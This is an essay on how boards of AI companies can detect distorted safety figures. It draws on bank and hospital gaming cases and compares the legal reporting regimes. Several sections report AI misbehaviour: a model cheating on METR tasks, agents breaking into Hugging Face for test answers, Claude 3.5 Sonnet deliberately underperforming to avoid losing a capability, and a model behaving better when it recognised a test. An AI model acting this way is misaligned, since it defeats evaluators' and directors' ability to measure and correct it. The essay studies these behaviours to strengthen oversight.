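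Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes how managers told the board's risk committee about 230 dismissals in May 2015 without giving a total for the whole bank. Directors took 230 to be the total, though it was about 4% of the eventual number. They say they learned the real figure in September 2016, when federal regulators and a city official announced a penalty, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. For the report, a committee of four independent directors had the law firm Shearman & Sterling conduct 100 interviews and search more than 35 million documents.

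The directors were writing about an affair that shareholders might blame them for. An adviser to investors had just recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors, so the board had a motive to stress what managers had kept from it. Even if the board's account is accurate, a director could have asked which offices and years the figure of 230 covered. Managers can mislead a board with little risk by giving a number without a denominator or a period, because such a number is hard to call false.

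### Hitting the target in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government published a yearly star rating for each public health care organization in England, based on about 50 targets. Managers with poor results risked dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected the evidence on how managers responded.

| Target | Reported improvement | What some managers did |
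|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst ambulance services went from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of services "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes |
| Emergency patients leave the department within four hours | Patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or canceled operations and brought in extra staff during the weeks that counted |
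| Emergency patients get a hospital bed within 12 hours | Not given | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds |
| New eye patients get an appointment within a set time | One large hospital met the target | Canceled and delayed follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years |

The eye clinic is the worst case, though its managers may not have falsified anything. New patients did get their appointments on time, but patients the target did not cover were harmed.

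Patient surveys suggest that official figures overstated progress on emergency waiting times. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Some of the gap could be because patients misremembered their waits or timed them from a different starting point than hospitals did. Waits may still have improved, since 69% of patients surveyed two years earlier said they had left within four hours.

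Bevan and Hood would keep targets, and their own figures support that position. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which, unlike England, had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the waiting lists, respectively, had waited that long. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a target. Managers probably improved the reported figures partly by working harder and partly by cheating, but no one systematically audited the data, so the proportions are unknown.

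They also describe two subtler effects, both familiar from Soviet factories. If this year's result sets next year's target, managers have a reason to avoid doing too well. A fixed target also gives those already beating it a reason to slip back toward it. An AI company whose safeguards stop 99% of attackers, against a minimum of 95%, might see the extra four points as an unnecessary expense.

### Thresholds, effort and dates in AI evaluations

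Capability evaluations leave managers more freedom than bank limits do, because the tests are new and the companies write most of the rules themselves.

A company can move the threshold as its models get near it. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic decided that significant help to an attacker was no longer enough to cross its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, saying the new wording tracks the danger better. Its February 2026 evidence on automated AI research concerned whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but the threshold now depends largely on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy that February, it said that capability levels had proved more ambiguous than expected, and that models could approach one without anyone being sure they had passed it.

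These reasons are serious, because a threshold written before anyone had seen such a model will often turn out to be badly worded, and keeping it just for consistency would be foolish. But Anthropic made the weapons threshold harder to cross at about the time when, by its own account, its models might have met the old one. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic had also amended that standard so that it no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor, while Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticized it as a weakening. An honest correction and a convenient one look the same from outside, so the board has to judge changes by when managers proposed them and whether anyone has ever proposed one that made the company's position worse.

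Weak testing is easier to hide, because nobody has to change a policy. The invented company's model scored 59 on the hacking test when it had 100 attempts at each task, above the trigger of 58. With ten attempts it scored 55. A head of evaluations who chose ten attempts could defend the choice as cheaper and normal, and the board would receive no warning. Giving the model fewer tools, spending fewer hours on prompts, or testing a version that refuses requests could lower the score in the same way.

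The timing of a test also affects what the board sees. A company that tests a model before its last stage of training may get a lower score than the finished model would. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. That may be true when the last changes are small, but a director can't tell unless someone tests both. If the board meets quarterly, managers can also keep a score from directors for almost three months by scheduling the test for the week after a meeting.

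### How METR scored a model that cheated

In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some attempts, meaning that it got a passing mark without properly doing the task. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success.

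Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 40 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if testers leave those attempts out. If the success rate falls by 10 points each time task length doubles, the 20-point gap between the first two rules equals two doublings. The model's horizon, the task length at which it reaches a set success rate, is then four times as long when cheating counts as success as when it counts as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest horizon figure was about 24 times the lowest.

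METR did not consider its June figures robust. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures are above that. METR was still right to publish all three. A company that had set a limit of 40 hours could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure, which is below the limit, and been truthful in its own terms.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring how much useful work a model can do, because an employer would not accept the result. It makes less sense when measuring how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, which was cheating but also showed that they could hack. Directors should have the company choose a rule for scoring cheating before testing begins, report the results under the other rules as well, and list the number of cheating attempts as a separate indicator.

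### Models that recognize the test

An evaluation can also mislead both managers and directors if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported an experiment on an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model found a document explaining that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. Although nobody had told it to fail, it scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The researchers designed the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result shows that it can but not how often it does.

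Anthropic reported in September 2025 that, in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of behavioral tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, it sometimes behaved worse, so some of its good behavior may have depended on believing it was being tested. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so 13% is closer to a minimum.

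Bevan and Hood discuss a human version of this problem, the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. Old records show that a statistical check on death rates would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that the check would probably have failed if he had known about it, because he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and he could have kept the number of deaths below the alarm level. Records are more trustworthy when the person producing them didn't expect a check. For an AI company, those records are the logs of ordinary use, including the work that agents do inside the company. If a model misbehaves in one test in 1,000 but in one ordinary session in 200, the tests understate how often it misbehaves.

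### What a good reading can mean

When a reading is within its limit, directors may be facing any of four situations. Bevan and Hood say a central controller cannot tell from the reported figures which one it is.

| Situation | At an AI company | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | Safeguards stop 97% of attackers, as reported | Checks that find nothing |
| Good on what the company measures, bad elsewhere | Staff strengthened the hacking filter and neglected the biology filter | A list of dangers that no indicator covers |
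| The figure is right, but the purpose has failed | Staff review every alert in 15 minutes by dismissing most of them unread | Reopening a sample of alerts |
| Somebody has altered the figure | Testers recorded a failed run as "invalid" and repeated it | An audit of the original logs |

A board needs several checks because each one catches a different problem. An audit of the logs, for example, would miss the problem in the third row because every entry is genuine.

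### Who calculates the figure

The person who calculates an indicator should not benefit from a good reading. JPMorgan broke this rule because the mathematician who built its new model worked for the office whose risk it measured. At Wells Fargo, the retail bank's risk staff answered mainly to the executive who ran it, and she resisted scrutiny from the rest of the company. Wells Fargo's independent directors criticized this arrangement.

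Independent reviewers help only if they have enough time and can refuse to approve a figure. At JPMorgan, a separate group that reviewed risk models approved a new one even though the automation it had asked for was missing. An AI company's head of evaluations usually understands the tests best and must be involved, but the board can have somebody else, such as the risk officer, confirm the figure and can give that person the right to delay the quarterly report.

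### Frozen definitions, with both versions in the report

A board can freeze the definition of every indicator for a year. Managers may still propose changes, but each one goes into a log that directors read. An entry for the invented company might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Hacking score of the strongest model |
| Change | 10 attempts per task instead of 100 |
| Proposed by | Head of evaluations, October 20 |
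| Reason | Saves four days of testing per model |
| Reading under the old definition | 59, past the trigger of 58 |
| Reading under the new definition | 55, below the trigger |
| Other indicators near a trigger | Test attackers stopped; safety posts filled |

Saving four days of testing is a real benefit, and a board that saw only this reason might approve the change. Figures from both the old and new methods show the effect of the change. In January 2012, JPMorgan could have reported the old and new figures, $132 million and $66 million, side by side. Someone would then have had to explain which was right before the traders took the extra risk that the lower figure allowed. Silicon Valley Bank could have shown its loss under both the old and new assumptions. Both banks still had the old method, so the second figure would have taken little work to produce.

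Directors should require both the old and new versions of an indicator for at least two quarters, and for longer when the change involves a capability threshold, since companies may not test against a threshold every month. It is also sensible to forbid changes to an indicator that is past its trigger unless the board agrees. That rule would have caught both banks. Its drawback is that the tests that most need replacing are often the ones that have just become too easy for a strong model. If a model scores full marks on an old test, staff can run the old test once more, report the perfect score as a breach and propose the new test on the same day.

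The evidence for these rules comes from failures they might have prevented. No study compares companies that froze their definitions with companies that did not.

### A second measure of the same risk

Early in 2012, a second JPMorgan model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to its actual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". Silicon Valley Bank's regulators also had a second measure. A June 2022 Federal Reserve report ranked banks by the unrealized losses on their bonds relative to their capital, and every bank ranked above Silicon Valley Bank was smaller, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. An earlier Federal Reserve report had noted the breach of the bank's own limit at the end of 2021.

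In both cases someone produced the right warning, and it made no difference. A second measure works only if a disagreement with the first obliges someone to act. The board could, for example, require that when two measures of the same danger differ by more than an agreed amount, managers explain the gap in writing and use the worse figure until they have done so. Under that rule, the $6.3 billion estimate would have remained in use until somebody found an error in it.

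The patient surveys in English hospitals are a better example for AI companies because patients had no stake in meeting the target. For a hacking score, the equivalent could be results from outside testers or from security firms that use the model without its filter. If these outsiders regularly get better hacking results from the model than the company's own staff do, the company's scores are too low.

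### Audits, visits and surprise

In 2002 auditors made unannounced checks of waiting-time figures at 41 English health care organizations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. This is the best available evidence on how much such an audit can find, and it suggests that most errors are not deliberate. If 7% of figures were deliberately wrong, an internal auditor checking ten at random would have about an even chance of including at least one. An auditor checking ten every quarter would very probably find one within a year.

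An audit must cover the source of the data. Auditors who checked only whether managers followed the approved procedure would have passed the eye clinic. They would also have passed the ambulance services unless they had plotted the response times, which clustered suspiciously just under eight minutes. An AI company's auditors can look for the same pattern, such as several evaluations in a row that score a point or two below a trigger.

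Bevan and Hood recommend making the checks less predictable. A speed camera deters drivers who know where it is, as long as they don't know whether it is switched on. The board's reviewer could pick the week of a test at random, hold back some of the questions until the day, or choose which staged attacks to run without telling the team that operates the monitor. Managers would know the method and see the details afterwards, so they could still object to an unfair test.

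Bevan and Hood also favor visits, because inspectors learn things in conversation that staff do not enter on a form. Staff at a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where many patients died, were distressed by what was happening, and a visitor might have noticed long before the statistics were clear. According to research that Bevan and Hood cite, inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes almost always get a useful tip-off from a member of staff during a visit.

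Directors of an AI company could check the figures managers give them by meeting evaluators and security staff once or twice a year without managers in the room. Wells Fargo employees were complaining about sales pressure well before the board learned the full extent of the problem, and the Los Angeles Times published their complaints in 2013. Directors could ask each evaluator what score a determined attacker would get from the model. If the answers cluster around 70 and the board report gives 59, the report may understate the risk in a way that no indicator would reveal. Managers may fear that directors will start giving orders to their staff, so the board should agree that its members will only ask questions and listen.

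### Pay

People are more likely to distort a figure that affects their pay or job security. Wells Fargo's sales targets led branch staff to invent accounts, and the English ratings put managers' jobs at risk. The simplest rule is that nobody's bonus should depend on an indicator they calculate or can easily influence.

The argument for tying bonuses to safety measures is that pay gets people's attention. At Texas City, the share of safety actions that staff closed on time fell after BP dropped it from the bonus formula. It is impossible to tell from the rate whether staff had really been closing more of them before or only recording more as closed. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion when an important part of the job goes unmeasured. The model applies to AI companies,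 where safety is an important part of the job that goes unmeasured.

A board can reward honest reporting instead of good risk figures, for example by holding back part of executives' pay for several years and keeping it if a later audit finds that they misled directors. Wells Fargo did something similar, but only more than five years after the dismissals began. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that it was taking back another $28 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, which brought the total pay actions to more than $180 million. A rule that executives know about in advance is more likely to change what they report.

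Bonus rules cannot remove the largest incentive to distort risk figures at an AI company, because senior staff usually own shares whose value depends on releasing models. Evaluators often own shares too, but the board can at least make sure that the reviewer who checks the figures owns none.

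## Matching board reports to legally required disclosures

AI companies now report on safety to state governments, European regulators and the public, and since November 2026 Anthropic has also had to report to investors. A manager who changes a figure for the board has to keep it consistent with these other reports. Directors can use them to check the board report, and a risk that looks small there but large in a state filing needs an explanation. But the reports follow different definitions and deadlines, so honest reports can also disagree.

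### Three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) mainly applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must publish a framework that explains its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its internal governance and how it manages the risks of using its own models. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

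Under this law, a release means giving the model to someone outside the company, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company sends these summaries every three months, unless it tells the state in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

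Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so most of them would count only under the fourth category.

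The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company has only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Internal-use summaries are due every three months unless the state office that enforces the law agrees to another schedule. The office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation.

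In 2026, Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, which goes significantly further than the other two laws because it requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, though the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies.

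The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior staff in charge of them enough power. The lead auditor signs the report. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The act does not require the company to give the report to its directors, so they could in theory read the public version before the full one.

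The three laws contain little about directors. California and Illinois require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers or violations. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

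This quarterly duty is valuable because it prevents managers from withholding complaints they consider too minor. But the channel is only for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to use a different route.

### The European code

The EU AI Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

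The code's safety and security chapter requires companies to send two main documents to the European Commission's AI Office. One is a framework like California's, and the other is a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards, due by the time the company puts the model on the European market. Companies must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The theft of model weights must therefore be reported even if nobody gets hurt, unlike in the American states.

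The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body. The people who check the company's risk management must report to that body, which resembles the arrangement in banks. However, the code doesn't specify how often they must report or what the reports should contain.

### Investors and the White House accord

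Listed companies report to investors by filing an annual report and shorter interim reports, traditionally every quarter, with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their filings describe the main risks to the business and the board's role in overseeing them. A 2023 SEC rule also requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. None of these rules requires companies to report a model's evaluation scores, and a model that could endanger the public would appear in the filings only if it also mattered to investors.

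The reporting duty of public benefit corporations is less familiar but may fit the board's work better. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's stated purpose, in its prospectus, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such companies to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well they are promoting their purpose. The statement must include the objectives and standards the board has set, and facts showing how the company measures up to them. A board could adopt its risk indicators as some of those standards.

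On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

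The accord described in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

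The accord comes closer than any of the laws to requiring a board report. But it sets no schedule and names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also leaves open what counts as an independent committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, with two outside directors, probably qualifies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a less clear case because it belongs to the foundation that controls the company, which may not be the right board.

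### Board report and legal duties compared

The table matches the board report proposed earlier with each set of rules. In the second column, "gap" means the law requires something that the board report lacks. Elsewhere in the table, it means directors would receive something that the rules don't require the company to report to anyone.

| Item | Board report | State laws | EU rules and code | Investors | White House accord |
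|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and triggers | Full board, yearly | Public: thresholds in the framework. Changes within 30 days | AI Office: full framework, within 5 business days of approval | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Training run | Safety committee, 10 working days before the start | **Gap** | Commission: notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the size threshold | **Gap** | Board committee, no date |
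| Capability evaluation | Safety committee, 5 working days after the last test | Public: summary by release | AI Office: Model Report by release, and usually every six months for the strongest models | **Gap** | Board committee, no date |
| Public release | Safety committee, 5 working days before | Public: transparency report by release | AI Office: same Model Report | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Internal deployment | Safety committee, 5 working days before | State: summary of risk assessments, every three months | Usually a **gap** until release | **Gap** | Board committee, no date |
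| Safeguard indicators | Full board, quarterly | **Gap** | AI Office: safeguards described in the Model Report | **Gap** | Board committee, no date |
| Near misses | Full board, quarterly | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Serious incidents | Chair in 4 hours, full board in 24 | State: 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois). Emergency authority: 24 hours if lives are at risk | AI Office: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Public: 4 business days, for material cybersecurity incidents | **Gap** |
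| Outside review | Paragraph in each evaluation report | Public and state: yearly audit from 2028, within 30 days (Illinois) | AI Office: in the Model Report | **Gap** | Board committee, no date |
| Staff complaints and responses | **Gap** | Officers and directors, quarterly (not New York) | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Whether the company follows its own framework | **Gap** | Part of the Illinois audit | AI Office: yearly assessment, within 5 business days | **Gap** | **Gap** |
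| Progress on the public benefit | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | Shareholders: every two years (Delaware) | **Gap** |

No regime requires a regular count of near misses, though near misses were the earliest warnings at OpenAI in 2026. The American laws also do not cover a training run until the company uses or releases the model. A board that received only what the law requires would therefore miss the figures most likely to reveal a problem in time.

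The quarterly report should add three lines to fill the gaps in the second column. The first two should cover staff complaints and breaches of the company's own framework. The third should list what the company has told regulators, investors and the public since the last meeting, so that directors can compare it with what they were told.

The rules may change quickly. California and Illinois can let companies meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditors of AI companies. The White House accord also raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. A company that designs its records around California's forms would have to rebuild them each time the rules changed.

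### One record for every version

An AI company is better off keeping a single internal record of each test, incident and decision, and writing every report from it. Listed companies similarly record each financial transaction once, then use the same accounts for tax returns, bank reports and shareholder reports, which legitimately show different profits because the rules differ. An AI company needs four of the same controls.

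The company should keep a list of the terms it uses and how each regime defines them. For example, the three state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the phrase for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic could therefore truthfully call catastrophic risk low in a Risk Report and moderate in a state filing. A director who didn't know the term had two meanings would think one of the documents was wrong.

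The laws also limit which behavior counts. A cyberattack falls under the state definition only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. The hypothetical company's 1% tolerance concerns criminals who use its model to help them attack. Those criminals may supervise the model closely, so the company's most important figure for the board might not belong in its state filings.

Every figure in the record should carry the test date, the model version and the test version, and every report should give a cutoff date. Like accountants, an AI company should also check for important events between the end of the reporting period and the day it publishes. Otherwise it could file a summary on March 31 that is accurate as of March 1 but badly out of date.

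Before an AI company sends out any safety report, someone who did not write it should compare each claim with the company's records, the latest board report and earlier public statements. That person should explain any difference, as an accountant does when reconciling a company's books with its bank statement. The cause may be different dates, different definitions or permitted redactions. If it is none of these, there is a mistake, and the company has to correct every version that contains it.

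**Named sign-off.** Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every company that reports to the SEC have had to personally certify its annual and interim reports. They usually ask the managers below them to sign for their own parts first. At an AI company, the head of evaluations could sign for the scores, the risk officer for the reconciliation, the chief lawyer for whether every required filing went out, and the chief executive for the whole report. The Illinois auditor would then check what they had signed.

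These controls make reports consistent, which is not the same as making them true, so boards still need outside testers and random audits.

### A model that only employees use

Suppose the invented company operates in California and New York and has recently listed its shares. On March 1, 2027, it lets 300 of its engineers use a new model as a coding agent. The model scored 63 on the hacking test in February, below the board's limit of 66. The company reports that result in its quarterly summary to the two states on March 31. On April 6, testers repeat the test with better tools, and the model scores 68.

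Staff record the new score with its date, the tools used and the number of engineers who have access. They do not enter a verdict such as "safe" or "catastrophic", because the board and the states use the score to judge different risks. A score of 68 matters to the board because the company's customer safeguards are too weak to release such a model. For the states, the score is evidence about whether an agent could break out of the company's systems by itself. The risk officer therefore needs to compare the score with the limit and update the internal-use assessment.

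| Recipient | What the company sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the safety committee | Notice that the score has passed the limit and that 300 engineers are using the model | April 7 |
| Full board | The same notice, with what managers propose to do | April 9 |
| Safety committee | Evaluation report, with staff objections and the outside testers' paragraph | April 13 |
| Investors | Any correction to what the company has said about its models | Interim report in mid-May |
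| California and New York | Summary of the updated internal-use assessment | June 30 |
| EU AI Office and the public | Model Report and transparency report | At release, if there is one |

Crossing the limit is not a critical safety incident because nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone, so the 72-hour rule doesn't apply. The states could wait 85 days to learn what the directors knew within three days. California allows companies to send written updates between summaries, and the board should ask managers to send one in April.

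The reconciliation then compares the April score with the March summary. If the better tools did not exist in March, the summary was accurate when the company sent it. If testers had the tools in February and didn't use them, the summary was based on weak testing, so the company should correct it and the board should ask whether other scores have the same problem.

If the company's annual report correctly told investors in March that none of its models had reached the company's limit for hacking, and one has since reached it, repeating the statement in May would be misleading. If the news could move the share price, directors who know it must not trade the company's shares until it is public.

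### Candor and contradiction

Board papers can end up in court, as Blue Bell's minutes did, so a cautious lawyer might advise evaluators to avoid phrases such as "this could get people killed". A report written with a court in mind will tell directors less. Writing for publication has a similar effect, because authors know that rivals and journalists will look for the worst sentence.

The Delaware cases suggest that directors face more legal risk from a lack of safety reporting than from frank warnings, which would hurt them mainly if they ignored them. Blue Bell's board got into legal trouble because its minutes contained nothing about food safety, while Boeing's directors won their second case largely because they had received so many safety reports.

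A frank board report creates legal risk for the company when its public statements are more optimistic. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own framework. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company would struggle to claim good faith if it publicly reported that a model was well below its threshold a week after telling its board that the model was above it.

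For years Wells Fargo promoted to investors the number of products it sold to each customer, which unauthorized accounts had helped inflate. In 2020 the SEC charged its former chief executive, John Stumpf, over certifying misleading statements about that number. He settled for $2.5 million.

The state penalties are a much weaker threat than shareholder lawsuits. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the reporting rules in New York and Illinois. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties there, though employees can sue over retaliation.

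Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can also encourage vague frameworks, which are harder to break. A company that publishes a promise to notify its board within 24 hours risks a fine if it takes 30, a risk it could mostly avoid by promising only "appropriate oversight." Regulators therefore have good reason to set some minimum requirements themselves. In the meantime, a board that wants its reporting rules to be enforceable can have them written into the published framework.

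Companies can keep board reports candid mainly by writing them first and basing the public versions on them. Staff objections and uncertain judgments can stay in the board's copy, as long as no public statement contradicts them. Legal advice belongs in a separate document, so that lawyers have less reason to edit the evaluators' words and managers can't withhold a whole safety report by calling it legal advice. The internal-use summaries that go to the states can be almost as frank as the board's copy, because all three states exempt them from public records requests.

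A company could still put bad news only in the board's copy when the public ought to hear it too. From 2028, the Illinois auditor could compare the board's copy with the public disclosure, since the act gives auditors whatever material they reasonably need.

### The planned standards body

Many of these mismatches would disappear if companies agreed on definitions. Signatories of the White House accord promised to meet to set standards and best practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a separate body for AI safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. People familiar with the plan said the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working title may be Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a name The Information uses as a tag on the story.

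A body run by the companies could act faster than a legislature, and company staff know which measurements are possible. The refinery standard shows the risk, because company representatives dominated its committee and the most useful indicators were not made public. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. It sees standards bodies and voluntary review as a shorter-term measure.

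The new body would be more credible if people from outside the industry, including statisticians and regulators, could vote on its standards. It could start with a common definition of a near miss and a common way of reporting how hard testers tried, because neither reveals anything secret and no law yet requires either. The refiners needed about three years to produce their standard after investigators asked for one. Until AI companies have a common standard, a board can use its own definitions and have staff keep the underlying data so that old figures can be recalculated later.
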